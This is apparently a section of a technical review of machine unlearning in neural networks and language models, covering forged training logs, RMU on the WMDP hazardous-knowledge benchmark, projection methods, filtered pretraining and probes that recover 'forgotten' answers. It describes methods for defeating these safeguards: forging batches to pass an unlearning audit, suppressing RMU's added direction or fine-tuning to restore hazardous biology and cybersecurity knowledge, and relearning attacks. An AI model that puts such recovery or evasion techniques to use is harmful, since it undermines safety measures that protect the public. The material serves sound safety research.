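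An engineer who wants to avoid unlearning can take a complete training log and replace every batch that contained the deleted picture with one that lacks it but produces nearly the same weight update. The new log describes a way to reach the existing weights without the picture. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. If unlearning only requires a model that training on the remaining data could have produced, the engineer has met the requirement without changing the model.

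In a test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, random batches were drawn from the remaining data and the best match was kept. With 1,000 pictures per batch, the forged step was about $10^{-6}$ from the real one. Larger batches make forging easier because averages over more pictures vary less. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the change computed from a single picture, the variance of the average over $b$ pictures is $\sigma^2/b$.

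One reply is that a forged log is a single chosen history, whereas the strict definition of unlearning compares the whole range of models that ordinary random training would produce. Thudi and colleagues answer that the engineer can also choose how to sample the batches so that the two ranges match. The weights do not show whether the engineer sampled honestly. The researchers conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that an outsider has to check that the company ran it.

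The argument is weaker for whole classes because the theorem assumes that the original and replacement data come from the same distribution, and the experiments removed only single pictures. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each picture changes the constant in the truck score in proportion to $y - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to "truck" and $y$ is 1 for a truck and 0 for anything else. A picture of anything else can therefore only lower the constant. A batch with more trucks than the network's probabilities predict raises it, and no batch without trucks can produce the same update.

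A close match with retrained models cannot show that a single record, such as one patient's scan, was never used, because other scans could have led to the same weights. Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs of which data went into each computation. But an engineer could obtain a valid proof by actually running the forged batches, so they add that an auditor would also need to control where the replacement data came from.

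## Hazardous knowledge: methods that make forbidden topics look alike inside the model

In the image experiments, merged features were a side effect of unlearning and often a sign of damage. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the most widely used unlearning methods for language models, merges hidden states on purpose. It trains a model to give nearly the same hidden state to every text on a forbidden subject. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with the WMDP benchmark, which researchers still use to test RMU and its successors.

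### What WMDP measures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) asks questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. It is called a proxy because the questions cover precursors, components or topics closely related to the most dangerous information, rather than that information itself. A model that lacks this background probably can't help much with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model can know many separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

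Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Specialists removed questions they considered too sensitive, including 122 on biosecurity. An early version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public release.

Each question has four options, A to D, and the model's answer is the letter with the highest score, so guessing is right about 25% of the time. To check whether the model has lost other abilities, evaluators usually also report its accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the same format that covers 57 subjects.

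Li and colleagues built the forget set from biology papers and material from code repositories, without including the questions themselves, because they wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of it. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

### How RMU works

Before training starts, RMU picks a layer $\ell$ and draws a random vector $u$ of length one, which then stays fixed. Training minimizes

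$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,\lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,\lVert h_\ell(x) - h_\ell^{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{before}}$ is the hidden state in the original model. The first term pulls the hidden states of hazardous texts toward a single point, $c\,u$, and the number $c$ sets how far that point is from zero. The second term keeps the hidden states of ordinary texts, usually Wikipedia articles, where they were in the original model. The number $\alpha$ sets how much this second term counts.

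The direction of $u$ has no meaning. The later layers received nothing like $c\,u$ in ordinary training, so when a hazardous question produces it, the model outputs wrong answers or gibberish.

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU at layer 7 of the 32-layer Zephyr-7B. They trained for 500 steps with $c$ set to 6.5 and $\alpha$ to 1,200, changing only layers 5 to 7. The table gives their results and those for two methods also used in the image experiments.

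| Zephyr-7B | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1% | 63.7% | 43.5% |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| SSD | 40.7% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| RMU | 56.8% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0% | 23.7% | 26.5% |

After RMU, the model's accuracy on both subjects is close to chance, and its MMLU score is about one point lower. Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive RMU, a variant that sets $c$ separately for each text, in proportion to the length of that text's original hidden state.

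The MMLU average hides losses in some subjects. Li and colleagues tested an early version of RMU, which pushed hidden states along a meaningful direction instead of a random one. Accuracy on college biology held up, but accuracy on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply.

### Near-collisions made on purpose

The first term of the loss rewards near-collisions. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, show this by splitting it in two. For $m$ hidden states $z_1, \dots, z_m$ with mean $\bar z$,

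$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\lVert z_j - c\,u\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z - c\,u\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert^2.$$

The first term on the right measures how far the average state is from the target, and the second measures how spread out the states are. Suppose two sentences have the states $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and the target is $(0,6)$. Their squared distances from the target are 37 and 45, which average 41. The squared distance from the mean state, $(2,0)$, to the target is 40, and the spread adds 1. The total can reach zero only if both sentences have the target as their hidden state, which makes their states identical.

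In practice, the states do not quite reach the target. If two states are each within 0.3 of the target, they are at most 0.6 apart, which is about 9% of the target's length when $c$ is 6.5. A tester with a tolerance of 10% would count them as a near-collision, whatever the two sentences were about.

Dang and colleagues measured the cosine between $u$ and the hidden states of the forget set. For larger values of $c$, most cosines were close to 1, the maximum. That makes near-collisions likely but doesn't guarantee them, because two states of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are still 14% of that length apart. With $c$ at 6.5, RMU was effective from layer 3 to layer 10, but in later layers the hidden states were already longer than $c$, and training barely changed their length.

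Near-collisions also explain why RMU resists some attacks through the prompt. Li and colleagues used an automated attack that adds optimised text to a question. It extracted answers from the original version of the larger Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. Dang and colleagues point out that such an attack depends on measuring how each change to the prompt affects the output. If every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same hidden state, changing a word has almost no effect, so the attack gets no useful signal for choosing the next change. This makes the knowledge harder to reach through the prompt, but it may still be in the weights.

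A tester might compare true and false statements about a virus. After RMU, both have nearly the same state at layer 7, so the model would pass the test. But a statement about a different virus or about laboratory equipment would also have nearly the same state, because RMU has merged the whole subject, not just the true and false versions of each fact.

Shkabrii and colleagues measured how this affects related knowledge. They taught a small model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then had it unlearn the occupations of 256 of them. RMU brought accuracy on occupations close to guessing, but accuracy on majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Their method, PINT, kept accuracy on majors at 97%. PINT trains the model so that its final hidden states carry no information about the next token of the forgotten text. Identical states would meet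 this condition, but the states can also differ as long as the differences don't help predict the next token.

A near-collision at layer 7 is also weak evidence about the rest of the network, because RMU leaves the five lowest layers and the 24 layers above layer 7 unchanged. In the hospital example, merging the states at layer 2 left the allergy records intact at layer 1. With RMU, knowledge can also survive in the layers above the merged one. Those layers may still be able to complete a fact about a virus if they receive a hidden state that identifies the virus.

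The model must also recognize hazardous text before it can scramble the text's internal representation. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a prompt triggers the distortion, it affects the hidden states of all the tokens that follow. We would not expect this reaction from a model that had never read about the subject.

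### Recovering the answers

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compared Zephyr-7B before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' hidden states diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, where the unlearned model's states contained a large added vector, which they call "junk". They then stopped the unlearned model from using that vector's direction, without teaching it any biology or computer security. It wrote coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and 45% on the cybersecurity questions. For a model that fell from 64% to 29%, regaining 71% of the loss would bring it to about 54%.

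The rest of the lost accuracy did not come back. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU repurposes neurons that used to contribute to hazardous answers so that they produce junk instead, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive. "Mostly shallow" is a fair description for biology, but in cybersecurity more than half of the loss remained. The remaining loss may not be permanent either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a related intervention that brought biology accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights.

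A 2026 test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct had similar results. The model's accuracy on the biology questions was 73.2% before unlearning and 28.0% after RMU. Suppressing the added direction raised biology accuracy to 53.9% and left MMLU accuracy roughly unchanged. Suppressing random directions caused no significant recovery. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on school mathematics, which contains no biology, raised biology accuracy to 69.5%. MMLU accuracy fell by three points, so a general improvement can't explain the gain in biology.

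The same test covered five other unlearned versions of the model. In the version unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term, the mathematics training raised biology accuracy from 26% to 54%, but it also raised MMLU accuracy from 25% to 55%, so it had probably repaired general damage to the model. Multiple-choice accuracy can also exaggerate recovery. When suppressing the direction changed the RMU model's answer, only 40% of its written explanations supported the correct choice, compared with 63% for questions it had answered correctly all along.

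Li and colleagues had looked for hidden knowledge in their early version of RMU by training linear probes on half of the WMDP questions and testing them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than guessing, and Li and colleagues concluded that the method did more than mask the knowledge. The later recoveries, although from a different version of RMU, suggest that this conclusion was too optimistic, since a linear probe can miss information that the model's later layers can use.

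In a reply to Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of the WMDP benchmark's authors said the team was mainly thinking of private models, where a company lets customers fine-tune a model and then unlearns hazardous knowledge before serving it. Nobody outside the company can alter the hidden states in that setting. The author was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning.

### Deleting a direction instead

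A *projection* removes part of each hidden state instead of pushing it toward a random point. If $q$ is a vector of length one, the projection that deletes its direction replaces each state $h$ with

$$Ph = h - (q \cdot h)\,q.$$

Projecting out the direction $q = (0.6, 0.8)$ makes the states $(2,1)$ and $(5,5)$ identical. Their dot products with $q$ are 2 and 7, so the projection subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ from the first and $(4.2, 5.6)$ from the second, and both become $(0.8, -0.6)$. They become equal because the original states differ by $(3,4)$, which is five times $q$. The state $(5,4)$ becomes $(1.28, -0.96)$ and stays distinct because its difference from $(2,1)$ is not a multiple of $q$.

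Projection has an advantage over RMU because it makes two states that differed only along $q$ identical. RMU usually leaves a small difference, which retrained later layers could amplify.

*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRP, a method that inserts a projection matrix $P = I - Q^\top Q$ after chosen layers of a language model. The rows of $Q$ are the directions to delete. They start as directions that are prominent in the material to forget but absent from the material to keep. Training then adjusts only $Q$, to raise the loss on the material to forget and keep it low on the material to keep. By default, MRP uses two layers and deletes two directions for each subject.

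Wu and colleagues tested relearning on school science questions, not on WMDP. They made Llama-2-7B unlearn questions about how genes determine traits, then simulated an attacker by training it on neighbouring biology topics. After five passes through that material, the model answered 38.3% of the unlearned questions correctly, compared with about 35% for guessing. Models unlearned with other methods, including RMU, returned to around 50%.

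On WMDP, they unlearned the three subjects one after another. They scored each method by the share of useful ability it kept minus the share of hazardous knowledge that remained, so a perfect score is 1. After all three subjects, MRP scored 0.89 and the best alternative scored 0.81. RMU fell from 0.89 after one subject to 0.26 after three. Wu and colleagues say such declines happen because later rounds of unlearning partly reverse earlier ones.

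The relearning result is encouraging, but a copy of the deleted information may survive elsewhere, possibly in the same layer. Suppose a hidden state consists of a patient's number $n$, an allergy record $b$, and their sum $n + b$. For patient 4 with $b = 1$, the state is $(4, 1, 5)$. Deleting the second number gives $(4, 0, 5)$, and the next layer can still compute the record as $5 - 4 = 1$. MRP's training discourages only copies that the model uses to answer, so copies that the model ignores may remain.

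The projection leaves the layers below it unchanged, and a layer above it may be able to supply the fact again from the name of a virus or a patient. A tester would have to probe the layers on both sides of the projection and compare the results with those from a reference model that was never trained on the fact.

The original weights also remain, because MRP trains only the inserted matrices, and someone who can edit the model can remove those matrices. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a projection for a different purpose, to confine an edit to directions that ordinary texts hardly use. They store the edit in small add-on matrices and note that removing these restores the original computation. This lets a company reverse the edit easily, but it also means that the edit only suppresses the knowledge.

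A test based on near-collisions could easily rank RMU and MRP in the wrong order. RMU gives hazardous texts nearly identical states but is easy to reverse. MRP deletes two of Llama-2-7B's 4,096 directions per subject, so most pairs of prompts still differ in the remaining directions, yet it resisted relearning better than RMU in Wu and colleagues' test.

### Recent results on WMDP

Research in 2026 has concentrated on making unlearning harder to reverse. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, argue that existing methods edit the wrong directions in a model's internal states. They analysed the 50 directions in which Llama-3.1-8B's states vary most across hazardous biology texts. These directions also account for 36% of the variation across harmless texts from the same field, and they correspond to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the". Changing them damages general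 ability but removes little hazard-specific knowledge.

An attacker's fine-tuning also changes those directions. Within the directions that Sondej and colleagues analysed, the top 50 received 34% of the attacker's update and 33% to 41% of the update from standard unlearning methods. Relearning therefore tends to reverse the changes that unlearning made. RepSelect weakens these directions before each update, which reduces their share of the update to about 6%. After relearning, the probability of the forgotten answers had fallen 4 to 40 times as much with RepSelect as with the best competing method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a similar explanation for RMU and proposes a version that removes the main directions from the hidden state before computing the loss.

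*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds protection against relearning to a different method, NPO, which lowers the probability of hazardous texts relative to the original model. With NPO alone, Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy was 26% after unlearning and 51% after three passes of relearning. With the added protection, accuracy stayed at 26%, although it reached 36% in a test with 60 relearning samples.

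A model can also resist relearning because it no longer works. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning raised the WMDP accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 27 percentage points after RMU and 30 after Adaptive RMU. Some other unlearned versions regained little, but their general abilities had already collapsed.

Unlearning now works on much larger models too, at least as measured by their answers. Shkabrii and colleagues used PINT on Llama-3-70B and lowered its accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. But PINT's objective applies only to the final layer, so earlier layers may still hold information about the answers.

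### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed most of the hazardous material from the data before training their models. They made a list of terms from biology papers and flagged documents containing at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

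The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model answered about 50% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The filtered models scored far lower, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, while post-training safeguards failed more than ten times sooner.

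These models are the closest thing to a reference that was never trained on hazardous knowledge. They should fail a collision test, because questions about two different viruses contain different words and so should produce different states. If an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model gives both questions nearly the same state, the unlearning method created that similarity, and the similarity is not a sign that the knowledge is absent.

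The reference is imperfect. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so their models also lack some harmless biology knowledge. These models can't serve as a reference for Zephyr or Llama, which were trained differently.

A filtered model can also show when unlearning has gone far enough. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained small models on Wikipedia, then had them unlearn biology. They stopped soon after the loss on biology articles passed that of a filtered model, trained without those articles, because any further increase would reflect damage. They also varied how much the models' hidden states for biology overlapped with those for other subjects. With RMU, the model with the most overlap lost about four times as much on the other subjects as the models with the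 least, for the same amount of forgetting.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information if it was in the prompt, for example from a web search. Circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles hidden states on harmful text, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

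## Invented authors and news articles: reading answers from hidden states

O'Brien and colleagues had to train a whole model on filtered data to get a reference model that had never been trained on the hazardous material. Making a reference model takes much less training when no existing model can have learned the facts, because researchers can add the facts in a short extra round of training and leave some out.

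TOFU's invented authors make this possible. Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few attributes for each author, such as a birth year, a genre and the parents' professions, and had it write the question-and-answer pairs from them. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) includes a question about who Jaime Vasquez's parents are and what they do for a living. The forget set contains 40, 200 or 400 pairs, covering 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two more sets of questions, on real authors and general facts, for checking whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge.

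MUSE uses real text. Its news half consists of BBC articles that appeared after the release of the language model Llama 2. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes the other half, in which the model should forget four Harry Potter books but keep pages from a fan wiki about them. MUSE tests verbatim memory by giving the model the start of a text to continue, and factual memory by asking questions. MUSE's creators, Shi, Lee and colleagues, had GPT-4 write the questions from excerpts and told it to avoid any that could be answered from common knowledge alone. One question is in which year, according to Elton John, the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish, and the answer is 2005.

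### A decoder at every layer

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used both benchmarks, and WMDP's biology questions, to look for answers that unlearned models no longer give. The probe is a copy of the model's own output head, attached to a lower layer. The researchers freeze the model and train the copy, $W_\ell$, on 80% of the forget set's question-and-answer pairs $(q, a)$, minimizing

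$$-\sum_t \log P_{W_\ell}\big(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$ and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. They then have the probe write answers to the other 20% in its own words.

| Benchmark | Model | Unlearning methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (10% of authors) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Whether the reply implies the correct answer |
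| MUSE news | Llama-2-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, SURE, SAM | Words shared with the correct text |
| WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU | Grade from 1 to 4 by a language model |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO. SURE comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on quantization. SAM adapts NPO so that small weight changes are less likely to undo the unlearning.

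On TOFU, probes recovered more from the hidden states of nearly every unlearned model than appeared in the model's output. On the news articles, probes at many layers reproduced parts of the text, and probes at the last few layers answered more questions correctly than the models did. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO lowered the grades for WMDP outputs almost to the minimum, but probes still extracted much of the content.

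For the stag-party question, the researchers compared the output with a probe at layer 28 of Llama-2-7B, three layers below the top. PARS is their own method.

| Unlearning method | Probe at layer 28 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2005 | 2004 |
| SAM | 2005, then repeated nonsense | 2001 |
| SimNPO | 2005 | 2000 |
| PARS | A phrase about Silicon Valley | 2012 |

Under the new probes, RMU leaked more than NPO or SimNPO, even though it left lower accuracy on the ordinary four-choice test (31%, compared with about 42% for the other two). RMU had also done well when Li and colleagues tested it with linear probes, but those probes had to choose among four options. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a method can pass such a test by disturbing the ranking of a few candidates at one position, even if a decoder could still write out the answer.

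The new probe is also linear, in that each token's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers. But it has far more weights, and it reads a new hidden state after every token it generates. It may also learn to ignore the large "junk" vector that RMU adds, which would fit the recoveries that Arditi and Chughtai achieved by suppressing that vector. The higher leakage also may not consist of the facts that the four-choice questions test, because a grader can give partial credit for general biology in a free-text reply.

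### Would the probe work on a model that never learned the facts?

The test questions were not in the probe's training set, so the probe cannot simply have memorized their answers. But an answer may still come from outside the forget set. For example, a model that had never read the BBC article could work out the year of the stag party from John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005, which newspapers reported widely long before Llama 2's training. All three unlearned models also started from the same original, so the three probes that found "2005" are not independent confirmations.

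Another problem is that the TOFU split may put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. Reisizadeh and colleagues say they divide the question-and-answer pairs, but mention no rule that keeps each author's pairs together. With a random split, the probe would train on about 16 of each author's 20 pairs and be tested on the other four. GPT-4 wrote all 20 from the same few attributes, so the answers can overlap. If a training answer mentions that Vasquez's father was a chef, the probe can learn to associate the name with that profession and use this to answer the question about Vasquez's parents.

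The probe is large enough to store such associations. Llama-2-7B's output head has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, about 131 million, and the probe for the news questions trains on 80 pairs. Early stopping limits memorization but doesn't rule it out. Even without shared subjects, a probe can learn what answers usually look like, for example that the answer to a question about a year is four digits starting with 20.

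A low score at the output can also make the probe look better than it is. After unlearning with SURE or SAM, the models' continuations of the news articles scored 0.0 for word overlap. Almost any English continuation would share words like "the" and "of" with the original, so the unlearned models had probably stopped writing normal news prose. A probe that restored fluent English would then score higher than the output even if it recovered no facts.

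Three controls would separate these explanations:

- Train the same probes on a model that never saw the forget set. Its score shows what general knowledge, fluency and guessing can achieve.
- Keep all questions about an author, or from one article, on the same side of the split.
- Shuffle the answers among the training questions, which measures how much the probe gains from answer patterns alone.

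Reisizadeh and colleagues report none of the three. They compare the unlearned models with the original, but that shows only how high a score can go. The missing reference, a model trained only on the retain set, would be easy to obtain. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) include one in their TOFU experiments in *Cascade*, though they use it to compare outputs rather than hidden states.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) turns the first control into a measure. They retrain several models without the forget set, run the same probe on each at every layer, and define the *ProbeGap* as the distance between the unlearned model's score and the retrained models' average. As with the deleted image classes, a score well above that average suggests retention, while a score well below it suggests over-unlearning.

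Some TOFU results are harder to attribute to the reader. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the benchmark into four more languages and trained models to reply "I don't know" to questions on 1% of the authors. When a model learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on English questions fell from 93 to about 3. The hidden states had changed mainly in the later layers. Steering the unlearned model back along the average direction of that change recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B.

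A single direction, used for every question, can hold little information about the answers to 40 questions about invented people. The researchers also checked that the models did not know the TOFU authors before training. Most of the recovered answers must therefore have come from the unlearned weights. This is better evidence of suppression than recovering them with a probe that has millions of trainable weights.

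### A theorem about hidden information

Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a model can hide an answer from its output while keeping it in the hidden state. Let $C$ be the question and any words written so far, $h = f(C)$ the last hidden state, $A$ the content of the correct answer, and $Z$ the next token the model produces. Choose a direction $v$ of length one and write

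$$h = \bar h + (\mu_A + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state, $\mu_A$ is the average displacement along $v$ for contexts with answer $A$, $\zeta$ is the remaining displacement along $v$, and $\xi$ is the displacement perpendicular to $v$. Any hidden state can be written this way.

The output head may be unable to detect movement along $v$. If a step in that direction adds the same number to every token's score, the probabilities do not change. Scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the head is from this perfect blindness. The theorem then gives two bounds:

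$$I(A;h) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_A)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(A;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A).$$

$N(\mu_A)$ measures how widely the averages for different answers are spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\zeta$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ makes the second bound zero and leaves the first unchanged, so the output seems to contain no information about the answer, even though the hidden state still does.

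The proof assumes that $\zeta$ is Gaussian noise, independent of both $C$ and $A$. That cannot hold in the paper's model, because $C$ determines $h$. Suppose a question always puts the state 3 units along $v$, and the average for its answer is 2.5. Then $\zeta$ is 0.5 every time, whereas independent noise would vary. The assumption holds only if $\tau = 0$, and the first bound then divides by zero.

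The first bound holds under a weaker assumption, because its proof needs $\zeta$ to be independent only of the answer, which could be roughly true across many questions. But a large $I(A;h)$ is little evidence of storage, since the hidden states of a never-trained model also identify the question and therefore its answer. In the second bound, the model's choice of token depends only on chance once $C$ is fixed, so $I(A;Z\mid C)$ is zero for every such model, including the original one that answers correctly. This quantity therefore can't measure whether an output has stopped leaking.

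Adding real random noise to the hidden states would satisfy the assumption, but the theorem would then describe a different network. The theorem isn't needed for the conclusion, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove much as Sevetlidis did, by adding the original model's features to a hidden layer and using an output head that doesn't depend on them.

### Training a model against its probes

PARS, the method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, trains the model and the probes against each other. The probes at four chosen layers learn to predict the forgotten text, and the model's weights then change to make the best probes fail:

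$$\min_\theta\;\big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,L_{\text{probe}}(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))\big].$$

The first two terms are NPO and ordinary training on the retain set. $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the total loss of the four probes after they are optimized for the current model, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ is their weights. Subtracting this loss rewards the model for increasing it. The probe term adds about two hours to training.

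The table gives results on the news articles. For the relearning columns, the researchers trained each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. The last column shows the estimated best score among 64 randomly sampled replies, which reveals answers that a model gives only occasionally.

| Method | Verbatim | Verbatim after relearning | Knowledge | Knowledge after relearning | Best of 64 replies |
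|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 | 88.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 |

PARS resists relearning best, but much of the text still returns, and 64 attempts still extract most of the answers. The researchers report that its advantage over SAM after relearning is 61% for verbatim text and 19% for knowledge, but the scores in their table give 35% and 10%.

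The results on TOFU are weaker. PARS lowered the share of correct answers from 26.7% to 13.0%, although the paper's introduction describes perfect forgetting. After relearning, the share was 20.4%, the same as for plain NPO. The best-of-64 score fell from 84.3 to 73.7, a drop of 13%, not the 82.7% stated in the introduction.

PARS may also have made the forget set conspicuous. It scored −104.6 on a membership-inference measure, compared with −1.8 for the original model and −3.1 to −6.3 for other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better unlearning. But a model never trained on text about these authors would probably assign the forget set a somewhat low probability, not an extremely low one, so an observer could use the extreme score to identify which text the engineer tried to remove.

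The probe's failure in the stag-party example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because layer 28 is one of the four layers that PARS trained against. A new probe at a layer that PARS did not train against, or a different kind of probe, would be a harder test.

### A signature of memorized text

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) instead tested whether a probe of the hidden states can detect that a model has memorized a text, without extracting any of the text. They used passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, mostly software licences, and wrote unmemorized imitations in the same style. They trained a linear probe on all but one of the passages and tested it on the one left out. To allow for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe that had to separate two sets of imitations.

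At the last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the probe was right 99% of the time and the comparison probe 46%. Such tests need a reference, because a model with random weights, which had memorized nothing, still produced nearly three fifths of the trained model's effect, averaged over all layers. Its effect disappeared only in the deep layers, where the trained model's remained.

Four published unlearning methods hardly changed the signature. On Pythia-70M, the probe at the last layer was correct on 13 of 14 texts (92.9%) before unlearning. The result was the same after gradient ascent, NPO and a method that teaches refusals, and fell to 12 of 14 (85.7%) after RMU. With so few texts, a probe with shuffled labels also reaches 92.9% at its best layer about one time in twenty.

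A small purpose-built transformer allowed a better comparison because it could be checked against a reference network, which the TOFU and MUSE probes lack. The transformer had memorized nine secrets, and the researchers trained it to imitate the reference network, which had seen the same prefixes with constantly changing endings and so had memorized none. The outputs then matched almost perfectly. The probability of a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.00003, and the two networks predicted other text equally well. But at one layer the probe scored 92% on the imitating network and 59% on the reference network. A probe also scored 100% after the researchers directly edited the weights that store the secrets.

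The signature is separate from the stored text, however. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M, the signature disappeared there, but the model could still reproduce the passages. The probability of each word fell by about 11% at most. A probe trained on naturally memorized passages also failed to detect a secret that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Models also learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so these results may not apply to them.

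### Fixed probes, refitted probes and other readers

Rupa and Andy then tried to remove the signature. Their method, PGA, trains the model so that memorized and unmemorized texts have the same position along the probe's direction at each layer, and refits the probe during training. An early version of the paper reported accuracy far below chance and described this as stronger erasure than chance-level accuracy. A later version corrected this. A probe that classifies all 14 texts wrongly is as informative as one that classifies them all correctly, because an attacker can reverse its answers.

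Another version of the method deletes a direction, fits a new probe, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats. After four rounds on Pythia-70M, the targeted probe scored 48%, and no score on five general benchmarks changed by more than 2.9 points. This shows that a linear probe of that kind no longer works at that layer, even if it is newly fitted.

Other probes can still recover the answers. PGA had changed only the state at the last token, and a linear probe that averaged over all tokens still scored 91% to 96% in the middle and later layers. When the researchers also trained against averaged states, that probe fell to about 55% at three layers, close to guessing. The best nonlinear probes at those layers still scored 70% to 79%, and a probe at the last layer returned to 93%.

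For example, suppose each hidden state is one number. Two memorized texts have the states −1 and 1, and two unmemorized texts both have 0. The two groups have the same average, and a single threshold can classify at most three of the four texts correctly. A probe that squares the number before applying a threshold can classify all four correctly.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that removing the difference in averages between forgotten and retained data limits how well a linear probe can tell the two apart. If $t$ measures the difference that remains, relative to the spread of the retained data, then the probe can explain at most $t/(1+t)$ of the variation in which group an input belongs to, and none when $t = 0$. The guarantee covers only linear probes at the edited layer.

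Yu and colleagues define what remains in a model as the best result over a chosen family of recovery functions, so the measure explicitly depends on which functions are allowed. A successful probe gives a lower limit on what remains for its family, but if a probe fails, a larger family might still recover more. The family cannot include every function, because a lookup table that pairs each question's hidden state with its answer would score perfectly even on a model that was never trained.

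A probe can test hundreds of questions, but each failure rules out only one kind of reader. An exact match of full hidden states would rule out all of them. If the sentence dating the stag party to 2005 had the same state at every position of layer 28 as the sentence dating it to 2004, no reader of that layer, linear or nonlinear, could pick out the true one. But the guarantee would cover only those two sentences, and language models almost never produce such matches.

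## Random birthdays and the dispute over relearning tests

A probe can miss knowledge stored in a layer it doesn't read. Fine-tuning can change every layer of an unlearned model, so it can restore knowledge wherever the weights still hold it. But if a tester fine-tunes the model on the forgotten facts and it then answers correctly, it may have either recovered the facts or learned them again.

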